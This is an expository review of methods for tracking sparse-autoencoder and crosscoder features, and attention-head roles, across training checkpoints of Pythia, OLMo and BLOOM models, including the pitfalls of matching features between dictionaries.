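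The simplest way to follow features over training is to fit one SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this in *The Birth of Knowledge* with 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, using exam questions from many subjects as input text. Fewer than 3 per cent of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent at the end. Along the way, the share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points in the next 10,000 steps.

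A frozen SAE has the same weakness as a frozen probe, so the fall may only mean that the representation moved. Sawmya and colleagues mention reorganisation as one possible cause. Their SAE also kept only one feature per question, so a low early count could mean that most early activations happened to lie near the same few directions. A dictionary learned from the final network would also have no feature for a structure that formed at step 5,000 and was gone by step 50,000.

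Three other methods give each checkpoint its own dictionary and then have to establish which features correspond.

| Method | Two features count as the same if | Can it run during training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A series of SAEs | They have the same position in successive dictionaries | Yes | A different feature can take over a position |
| A crosscoder | They share one feature value for each text | Only on checkpoints already saved | Its size grows with the number of checkpoints |
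| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | They are active on much the same text | Yes | Two SAEs may divide up the same activations differently |

### A series of SAEs

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives three reasons not to train a new SAE at every checkpoint. SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs trained on the same network can contain different features. Features from different SAEs are also hard to align. Finally, training 154 SAEs from scratch, one for each Pythia checkpoint, takes a lot of computing power.

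The SAE-Track method trains the first SAE from a random start on the activations at step 0. It then copies that SAE, trains the copy a little further on the next checkpoint's activations, and repeats this until the last checkpoint. Each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The method matches features across SAEs by number, so feature 20,242 in one SAE counts as the same feature as feature 20,242 in the next.

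This relies on activations changing gradually. If the gradient is never longer than G, a training step with learning rate η moves the weights by at most η·G. If moving the weights by one unit changes an activation by at most L, then

change in activation per step ≤ L·η·G

A small enough learning rate keeps the change below any chosen limit. But the bound applies to a single step, and most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 1,000 times looser. Xu and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation and acknowledge that real training may not meet its conditions.

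SAE-Track was applied to Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, mainly to the fourth layer of Pythia-410M. At step 0, some features already responded to a single token, such as "century". This is expected, because even a random network gives each token its own vector. Features for broader concepts came later, such as one for user authentication that responds to both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()".

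The researchers found three kinds of history in a sample of 256 features. Some features kept responding to the same token. Others started as noise and came to respond to a token or a concept. The rest switched from one meaning to another. One of these responded to words beginning with "Catal", such as "Catalonia" and "Catalogs", at step 0 and to Spanish names, such as Luis and Fernando, at the end of training.

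That last case is a problem for anyone who follows a feature by its position, because the position number stays the same whether the network turned one structure into another or the SAE reused a position whose old feature was no longer worth keeping. A separate check by Xu and colleagues suggests that the general convergence of features isn't a side effect of copying the SAEs, but it doesn't show what happened to any single feature.

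They also measured how suddenly features form. For each feature they took the 25 token positions where it was most active at the final checkpoint, and computed at every earlier checkpoint

progress = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

This measure rose smoothly for most features. Single-token features scored high from the start, while concept features started low, rose and levelled off. These results give some support to the premise that structures grow gradually, but the measure averages over 25 examples and can only be computed at saved checkpoints. It also can't be used to track features during training, because the 25 positions aren't known until training ends.

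The directions of the features kept drifting after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saw the same in BERT, where the weights of refitted probes kept changing direction after the probes' scores had levelled off.

### One crosscoder for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations from several checkpoints at once. For checkpoints 1 to T, it computes

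f = ReLU(E₁·x₁ + E₂·x₂ + ... + E_T·x_T + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜ·f + cₜ

where xₜ is the activation that the same token produces at checkpoint t. There is only one list of feature values, but every checkpoint has its own decoder, which has to rebuild that checkpoint's activation from the shared list. The loss adds up the errors and penalties for all checkpoints:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ·Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ·‖dᵢ,ₜ‖

Feature i keeps its number throughout, while its direction dᵢ,ₜ can turn, grow or shrink from one checkpoint to the next.

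The penalty makes it possible to date a feature. Suppose a feature helps to rebuild activations from step 2,000 onwards but is useless before that. All checkpoints share the feature's value, so the crosscoder can't set it to zero for the early ones alone. It can only reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's direction at those checkpoints. If the direction's norm is 0.05 at step 512, 0.2 at step 1,000, 0.7 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at step 10,000, the feature formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

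Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this reading of the norms with linear probes. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict which tokens activated the feature. The probe's error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.867. So when the norm is high, a linear probe can usually read the feature at that checkpoint. This also suggests that researchers could use a crosscoder or SAE to find a feature, then use the tokens that activate it as labels for a probe, which takes little compute.

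Crosscoders have two practical drawbacks. First, the feature values depend on all the checkpoints together, so whether a feature counts as active on a text at step 0 depends partly on the activations at step 143,000. Someone in the middle of a run can train a crosscoder on the checkpoints saved so far, but has to extend or retrain it when new ones arrive, and the old features may then change. Second, crosscoders are large. Ge and colleagues trained one with 98,304 features on 32 checkpoints of a single layer of Pythia-160M. Its encoders and decoders have

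2 × 32 × 98,304 × 768 = 4.8 billion

parameters, about 30 times as many as the model it examines.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to the matrix that turns the last activation into token probabilities. Each token has one set of feature values for the whole run, and each feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint. In this matrix, the norm of a feature's direction directly measures how far the feature moves the scores of its tokens.

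### What forms when in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Most features followed one of two patterns during training.

Some features existed in the random network. Their norms dropped suddenly at around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Most of the other features began to form at around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some rose steeply and others rose over much of the training run, so the premise of gradual growth holds for some features but not all.

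Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because a feature that first appears at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent.

The features' directions also changed sharply at around step 1,000, and for most features the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Later the features turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from shortly after the change. A probe frozen before step 1,000 would therefore be close to useless afterwards, even for a feature that existed all along. The change might also explain some of the low early counts that Sawmya and colleagues found with their frozen SAE.

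The model's loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and that its loss comes close to the lowest value possible with these statistics alone. They therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

More complex features tend to form later, but the link is loose. The researchers had a language model rate 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across many contexts). The correlation between this rating and the time of the feature's peak was 0.309, so complexity accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation. A clearer order appeared when they picked out known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B:

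- Features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- Induction features, which take part in copying of the "Ada Lovelace" kind, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
- Features that respond only within a particular kind of context formed over the same long period.

This order makes sense because the copying circuit needs information about the previous token. The earlier structure is also a modest example of the kind of precursor safety researchers hope to find, since it appeared well before the circuit that depends on it.

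The next question was whether the model uses these features. The researchers gave Pythia-160M sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". For each feature they estimated

effect = change in the feature's value × rate at which the model's preference for the right verb changes with that value

The change in value comes from comparing the sentence with a version that swaps singular and plural. The rate is a gradient averaged over ten points between the two versions.

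Features for plural nouns became important first. Features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later, and three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen top features ruined performance on agreement and copying tasks, and keeping only those features was enough to restore it. This is better causal evidence than a probe score because it comes from editing the network's activations.

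The result was weaker on a harder task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features hurt performance here too, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so the method had found some of the features needed for the task but not all of them.

Crosscoders can also show features appearing or disappearing when no such change happened in the network. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each present for a different stretch of training. When one disappeared, another appeared in its place. Larger dictionaries split the same concept into more of these features. The effect was rare and mostly involved features that are active very often, but when a feature vanishes, it is still worth checking whether a similar one appeared at the same time.

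### Which features matter at which checkpoint

A decoder norm shows how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, which can differ from how much the checkpoint relies on it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study networks that learn one task after another and distinguish several ways a feature can stop working. Its vector may shrink, or it may turn until it overlaps with other features, and both changes make the feature harder to read. Or the feature may still be fully readable, but its direction has changed and later layers still read the old one. The norm can then stay the same even though the feature has stopped working.

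Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measure importance directly. They give the model the start of a sentence and compare the probabilities of a right and a wrong next token, such as "is" and "are":

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is m with the feature switched off, minus m with it on. A positive value means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

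RelIE = |IE at checkpoint 2| / (|IE at checkpoint 1| + |IE at checkpoint 2|)

Suppose a feature has the same norm at both checkpoints, but switching it off raises m by 0.2 at the first and by 0.6 at the second. Comparing the norms gives 0.5, which suggests that the feature is equally present at both. The RelIE is 0.75, which shows that the later checkpoint relies on it more. With three checkpoints, RelIE becomes three shares that add up to 1.

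Switching off thousands of features one at a time takes too long, so the researchers estimate the effects with gradients. They checked the estimates by switching off the ten most important features for each task. The ratio of the real effects at two checkpoints correlated with RelIE at 0.945 for Pythia-1B and 0.952 for OLMo-1B, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for relative decoder norms. RelIE's advantage was largest between the two earliest Pythia checkpoints (0.957 against 0.710). In OLMo, norms did slightly better for one of the three pairs. Since RelIE estimates the same quantity that the check measures, the high correlations mainly show that the gradient estimate is accurate.

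Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose a few checkpoints from periods when accuracy or activations changed quickly, rather than covering dozens. For Pythia, they chose the checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Its accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

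The table shows how the importance of some Pythia features was divided among three of these checkpoints.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
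| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on particular word endings and single nouns. Later it relied more on features for whole grammatical groups. Many features gained or lost importance between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the test score would have missed this reorganisation.

In BLOOM, the most important features for number agreement overlapped more between languages at the end of training than at 55 billion tokens, although accuracy was similar at both points. The increase was largest among languages written in Latin script. Hindi shared fewer features with the others, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation and brackets.

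Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so small comparisons are practical. But the crosscoder did not capture everything the model uses. Replacing Pythia's activations with the rebuilt ones raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of the right token falls by about 42 per cent. An unwanted structure could be in the part that the crosscoder missed.

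### Matching separate SAEs

The third method trains an independent SAE at each checkpoint and then looks for matching features. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues used it on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). They trained 56 SAEs, covering four layers of each model at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). Each is a top-k SAE with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions and 32 active at a time.

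They identify a feature by where it is active, regardless of its direction. For a feature u at one checkpoint and a feature v at the next, they record both values at the same 20,000 token positions and compute the correlation:

r(u, v) = Σₛ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √(Σₛ (uₛ − ū)² · Σₛ (vₛ − v̄)²)

Here uₛ and vₛ are the values at position s, and ū and v̄ are their averages. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning things in pairs, then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has features A and B and the later one has X and Y:

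| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Taking the best pair first would match A with X and leave B with Y, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead matches A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6.

Stecher and colleagues accept a match only if r is at least 0.5. An unmatched feature at the earlier checkpoint counts as dead, and an unmatched feature at the later checkpoint counts as newly born. A chain of accepted matches is called a lineage.

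This threshold is fairly lenient. A correlation of 0.5 means that the two features share only a quarter of their variation, and two such links in a row don't guarantee any correlation between the first feature and the third. The matching also can't record a feature splitting in two. *Learning to Read Out* calls matching between separate SAEs error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. A feature's apparent death may therefore result from the second SAE's random initialisation.

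### About fifty persistent features

Most lineages were short. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found 51 that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, equal to about 2 per cent of the features active at the end of training. In Pythia-410M they found 49, or about 1 per cent. They call these lineages carriers and regard them as a scaffold around which the rest of the network develops.

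Most of the carriers formed early. At step 1,000, 37 of the 51 (73 per cent) and 29 of the 49 (59 per cent) were present. The loss of Pythia-160M was still above 5 at that point and fell to about 2.9 by the end of training. Roughly a third of the carriers were weakly active even in the random network.

The definition of a carrier favours early features. A carrier must last through four checkpoints, so it can start only at step 1,000, 10,000 or 40,000. The researchers also report that stricter definitions strengthen the result, with 100 per cent of carriers existing by step 1,000 when a feature must be present at all six checkpoints. That requirement guarantees the 100 per cent, because step 1,000 is one of the six.

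They then tested whether the model depends on the carriers by switching them all off at once in all four layers. For comparison, they switched off similar numbers of broad features that had not persisted and of narrow features, which respond to few tokens. The table shows the rise in loss, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Features switched off | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
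| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the carriers seriously damages the model's predictions. A rise in loss of 0.90 lowers the typical probability of the right token by 59 per cent, and a rise of 0.52 lowers it by 41 per cent. Testing whole groups revealed a difference between broad and narrow features that had not appeared when single features were switched off.

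The evidence that persistence matters is weaker than the evidence that the carriers matter. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent broad features overlap. In Pythia-410M they are well apart, but removing the narrow features, which were meant to be an unimportant comparison group, did more damage than removing the broad non-persistent ones. Removing the carriers in that model did about twice as much damage as removing the narrow features. The paper's headline figure of 91 times comes from Pythia-160M, where removing the narrow features had almost no effect, so dividing by that effect gives a very large ratio.

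Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 carriers of Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clear meanings, such as words that open a sentence, worsened performance by 0.001 in total. The figure for the 19 unclear ones was 0.91. Many of these respond to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and separators in web pages. The researchers argue that this answers the objection that the scaffold is only an effect of how the text is split into tokens. It seems to support the objection, because removing only the clear carriers had almost no effect. The interval for the 19 is very wide, though (0.06 to 2.55), so a few unusual passages may account for much of their effect.

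By the end of training, 64 per cent of active features in Pythia-160M and 53 per cent in Pythia-410M were linked to a carrier, directly or through a chain of other features. Two features are linked if the narrower one is active mostly where the broader one is active. These links show overlap in activity but don't establish that the carriers caused the other features to form.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

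A carrier's firing pattern, the set of tokens on which it is active, was mostly settled by step 1,000. But its decoder direction at that step had almost nothing in common with the final one, and it kept changing for the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues tested whether this change matters by giving the final carriers their directions from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the carriers.

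This agrees with the crosscoder study, which found that directions turned sharply at around step 1,000, and with SAE-Track, which recorded drift after features had formed. The texts that activate a structure are therefore a better way to follow it than its direction. A probe can be refitted on those texts at each checkpoint, while a frozen probe relies on the direction, which changes most.

If firing patterns settle early, they might also show which features will last. The researchers fitted a classifier to six properties of each feature at step 1,000, such as how broadly it was active, to predict which features would become carriers. The AUROC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. But only 37 of the 3,198 features active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 became carriers, and just four of those were among the 37 features the classifier ranked highest.

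Breadth was the strongest predictor of survival. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. Part of this difference may come from the matching. The correlation for a feature active at 100 of the 20,000 positions depends on far fewer examples than the correlation for one active at 2,000, so narrow features are easier to lose track of. These would include any unwanted structure that responds only to rare situations.

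### Gaps between checkpoints and a failed layer

The study has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, although Pythia offers ten. The scaffold is supposed to form in this period, so the data can't show whether the carriers appeared one by one or all together. The later gaps are longer, and a feature that formed at step 50,000 and disappeared by step 70,000 would be missed. The researchers may therefore report little change after the first 1 per cent of training partly because they looked less often.

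Repeating the analysis with other random seeds changed the number of carriers by at most 12 per cent. Training the SAEs with a larger budget served as another check. The group of carriers as a whole therefore seems fairly stable, even if individual matches are unreliable.

The SAE failed completely in the last layer that the researchers examined in Pythia-160M. Its number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, even though the model kept improving. The layer's activations had collapsed into a few dimensions, and the SAE could no longer describe them. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data raised the number of active features at the final checkpoint only from 37 to 38.

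In a table of feature births and deaths, this looks like many features dying at once. Someone monitoring a live run would need to compare the SAE's reconstruction error across checkpoints before concluding that the network itself had lost anything.

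## When structures merge, split or change their role

Any table of feature births and deaths depends on a rule for deciding whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next, so different rules give different histories of the same training run. Some recorded events are changes in the network, while others are artifacts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the matching rule.

### Four criteria of sameness

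| Two structures count as the same if | How to check | What can mislead between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same direction | Cosine between the directions | The whole representation turns and nothing else changes |
| They fire on the same tokens | Correlation or overlap on fixed texts | The structure grows, shrinks or merges with another |
| They have the same causal effect | Remove each one and compare how the output changes | Later layers change, or another structure compensates |
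| They use the same network parts | Compare the attention heads or units involved | Other parts take over the work |

The criteria can disagree even when each SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that even then, two features can share a direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles.

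Causal effect depends on both direction and firing. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, then

similarity of effects = similarity of firing × cosine between the two directions' effects on the output

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the later layers read only the first. A feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and another with direction (0.71, −0.71) each add 0.71 to that first number. If they fire on the same tokens with equal strength, removing either one has the same effect, but a researcher who compares directions would call them unrelated because they are at right angles.

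The formula applies to two SAEs trained on one fixed network. During training, the later layers change too, so a feature's effect can change even if its direction and firing pattern stay the same.

For tracking, the firing pattern is the most practical of the four, because it settles long before the direction does and doesn't require editing the network thousands of times. However, it depends on the choice of texts. Suvorikova and colleagues measured how strongly features in one SAE corresponded to features in another, first on stories about animals and then on stories about family. The correspondence differed significantly between the two topics in 91 of 120 tests, although neither the SAEs nor the network had changed. This is another reason to use the same texts at every checkpoint, and a judgement that two features are the same holds only for text of that kind.

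### A merger that looks like a death

Suppose researchers record firing on 20,000 tokens. At one checkpoint, feature A fires on 1,000 tokens and feature B on 600 others. At the next checkpoint, feature C fires on all 1,600. If every feature is simply on or off, the correlation between a small set of tokens and a larger set that contains it is

r = √(a·(1 − c) / (c·(1 − a)))

where a and c are the shares of all tokens in the smaller and the larger set. C fires on 8 per cent of tokens. A fires on 5 per cent, so its correlation with C is 0.78. B fires on 3 per cent, and its correlation with C is 0.60.

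Both correlations pass the threshold of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues use, but one-to-one matching can use C only once. It pairs C with A, which has the higher correlation, and counts B as dead even though C responds to all 600 of B's tokens.

Containment shows what happened. It is the share of one feature's tokens on which the other feature also fires.

| Earlier feature | Share of its tokens on which C fires | Share of C's tokens on which it fired |
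|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 of 1,000 = 100% | 1,000 of 1,600 = 62.5% |
| B | 600 of 600 = 100% | 600 of 1,600 = 37.5% |

C fires on every token that either earlier feature fired on, and on no others. If B had died and C were unrelated to it, C would fire on only about 8 per cent of B's tokens by chance.

A split is the reverse case, in which C divides into A and B. The matching procedure treats A as the continuation of C and B as new. A researcher might then search the training data from that period for whatever produced B, even though B's tokens already belonged to C.

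The errors get worse when more features are involved. If four features that each fire on 400 tokens merge into C, each has a correlation of only 0.48 with C. None passes the threshold, so the record shows four deaths and one birth.

A very broad feature can contain most of another feature's tokens by chance. One that fires on 90 per cent of all tokens will cover about 90 per cent of any other feature's tokens this way. Researchers should therefore divide the containment by the containing feature's overall firing rate. For B and C this gives 100/8 = 12.5, far above the chance value of 1. For a feature that fires on 90 per cent of tokens, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11.

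Suvorikova and colleagues use a more general method, optimal transport. Each feature gets a weight, which is its share of the total squared activation in its dictionary. A transport plan then moves all the weight from the features of one dictionary to those of the other, with a smaller penalty for moves between features that fire together. A feature's weight can go to several features or come from several. If all activations in the example are equally strong, C gets 62.5 per cent of its weight from A and 37.5 per cent from B. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the plan gives exactly these shares for a clean split on its own. In a full dictionary, other features can take some of the same weight, so the shares are less exact.

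### Mergers and splits that come from the dictionary

The same pattern can appear when nothing in the network has merged. Suvorikova and colleagues trained several SAEs on one small, fully trained language model, changing only the random seed. One feature in each of two SAEs responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 per cent of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second feature's weight. If the two SAEs had come from different checkpoints, this would look like a small feature merging into a larger one.

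Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the known failures of SAEs. In feature splitting, one SAE has a single feature, such as "mathematics", where another has several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry". This often happens when the second SAE has a larger dictionary.

Absorption affects a broad feature and a narrow one that occurs only with it. Suppose a network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and adds the two vectors for every text about a dog. As in the earlier example, a single feature for the combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty (1.41λ) than two separate ones (2λ). The SAE therefore tends to learn one feature for dogs and another for animals other than dogs.

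If the "animal" feature fired on 1,000 of the 20,000 tokens at one checkpoint, and 400 of those were about dogs, then after absorption it fires on 600. The correlation between the old and new versions is 0.77, so matching records the feature as having survived. The network represents animals exactly as before, but the change in the feature makes its concept of an animal seem narrower. A monitor attached to this feature would now miss every dog. For the same reason, a general feature for deceptive text could stop firing on one common type of deception.

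Stecher and colleagues tested whether absorption could explain the links between their persistent features. Of 916 links, 99.6 per cent joined features that shared fewer than half of their eight most typical tokens. They conclude that the links reflect shared contexts rather than a hierarchy like "animal" and "dog". However, eight tokens are a small sample, and the test doesn't measure whether the broad feature is inactive where the narrow one is active.

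### Different seeds, different features

The risk, mentioned earlier, that an SAE's random seed will produce false births and deaths is large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which two SAEs trained on the same Llama model with different seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, trained on ten models, shared somewhat more. They count a feature as shared if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature in the other SAE.

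Suppose each feature has a 50 per cent chance of turning up again in a newly trained SAE. A lineage needs three successful links to cover four checkpoints, so only one in eight would last that long even if the network never changed. The proportion would be higher for real features, because some turn up reliably and others hardly ever do, but a short lineage can still result from the measurement alone.

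The most important features can be less stable across seeds than features overall. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. In five of the ten models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features were shared between seeds, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features.

They trace this to a few extremely large numbers in the activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Suppose an activation contains the component (10, 0). An SAE can rebuild it with the feature (1, 0) at value 10, or with (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both at value 6.25, because their second entries cancel. A top-k SAE limits only the number of active features, so training does little to favour one solution over the other, and each seed ends up with a different set. Removing the first of the paired features leaves (5, −3.75).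 The second entries no longer cancel, so the model's predictions get worse and the feature looks important.

Delisle and Tan found an effective remedy for this fault. They removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest and added the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. In GPT-2, penalising large feature values raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. However, the share for the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68 per cent after they separated out the dominant direction, so roughly half of all features still depended on the seed.

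Stecher and colleagues used top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M, one of the five worst-affected models. Part of the damage from removing persistent features could therefore come from broken cancellation. Repeating the removal after taking out the dominant direction would show how much.

Rare features are also unstable. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted features by total activation in six combinations of model and dictionary size. The weakest features, which made up 10 per cent of the activation, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between seeds, while the strongest, which made up half, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's result, which concerns only the very top of the importance ranking. The instability of weak features is the more worrying result for safety, because it makes structures that respond only to rare situations harder to track.

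### A test with known features

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a feature is real, because two SAEs could be wrong in the same way. Nobody has a correct list of a real network's features to compare with, so Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used artificial activations made from 256 known features.

Each feature was a random direction in 64 dimensions, and about eight were active at a time. In some versions, half or more of the features belonged to pairs like "animal" and "dog", where the second never occurred without the first. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten settings, varying the share of such pairs, the penalty and the size of the dictionary. An SAE counted as successful if every true feature had its own dictionary direction within about 18° (a cosine of at least 0.95).

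None of the 200 succeeded. The SAEs recovered a feature in only 215 of 51,200 possible cases, or 0.42 per cent. For a typical true feature, the closest dictionary direction had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.35 for the closest of 256 random directions. The SAEs also used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. Despite these failures, they reconstructed the activations almost perfectly.

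Theory had predicted a different failure, in which nested features merge. With just two nested features, the best possible dictionary uses one direction for the broad feature and another for the combination. Plascencia found no merged feature in any run, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. None of a further 3,300 SAEs, trained in small batches as is usual in practice, merged features or achieved full recovery, though full recovery was impossible for 1,100 of them because they had too few features.

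Plascencia tested the basic SAE design without later improvements, and eight active features in 64 dimensions is a hard case, so these results don't show that all SAEs fail. Doubling the dictionary to 512 features raised the recovered share from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, the largest improvement from any change. The study does show that an SAE can have low reconstruction error without learning the correct features. Masip and colleagues give a similar warning about crosscoders, treating their features as approximations that allow approximate tracking. When two dictionary features merge, the network may never have used their directions separately.

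### Heads that trade jobs

Attention heads avoid some of these problems. Finding them doesn't require training a dictionary, and a given head, such as head 6 of layer 4, consists of the same parameters at every checkpoint, although its function can change during training.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was the name task from the crosscoder study, in which "John" occurs twice and the right answer is "Mary". At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the activations on all other connections with ones from a misleading sentence.

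In Pythia-160M, several heads stopped contributing to a task that the model could still perform. Head 6 of layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head helped to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" until near the end of training, when a head in the last layer began doing so instead.

The researchers then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. In the final model, the name task has three steps:

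1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Others use this to direct attention away from "John".
3. A last group copies "Mary" to the output or suppresses "John".

Researchers measured how much of the relevant effect at each step of the computation came from heads of the expected type. They repeated this throughout training, from the point when all the types were present, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step of the computation. The shares did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles.

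This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components that carry it out change, but it covers only one easy task in one family of models. The method is also somewhat biased towards finding stability, because the researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint by testing for the expected behaviour. Tigges and colleagues expect that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms. The set of components in each circuit was less stable than the algorithm, particularly in the two smallest models. For a task about choosing "he" or "she", this set changed substantially even late in training.

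In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026; not the Xu of SAE-Track) examined the heads that copy earlier sequences, as in the "Ada Lovelace" example. Xu studied three models with about a billion active parameters, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at up to ten checkpoints each. A head counted as a copying head if its attention to the right earlier token was at least 50 times its attention to others.

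The ability appeared early in all three models. But of the heads that were in the circuit at the beginning or the end, only about a third were in it at both times. In OLMo, this was entirely because heads joined later. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also lost the pattern.

Xu then switched off heads that had lost the pattern and measured how much worse the final model became at copying. Some of these heads had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text is. Others now attended to an earlier occurrence of the current token.

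| Heads | At first | At the end | Change in copying accuracy when switched off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in Pythia 1B | Copying | Attention sink | +0.3 points |
| One head in OLMoE (layer 10) | Copying | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| One head in OLMoE (layer 6) | Copying | Finding earlier occurrences | −3.1 |
| One head in OLMoE (layer 3) | Finding earlier occurrences | Finding earlier occurrences | −3.2 |

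The three Pythia heads had left the circuit. Switching them off caused a 10.2-point drop when the circuit first formed and no drop at the end. The layer 6 head in OLMoE had stayed in the circuit but changed roles, and now found where the current token had occurred before. It no longer showed the attention pattern of a copying head, but copying a sequence still depended on it because that step is required. The layer 3 head had never shown the copying pattern, so a search for that pattern would have missed it at every checkpoint.

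By contrast, the number of attention sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head that became a sink later stopped being one. A list of parts therefore identifies some structures better than others.

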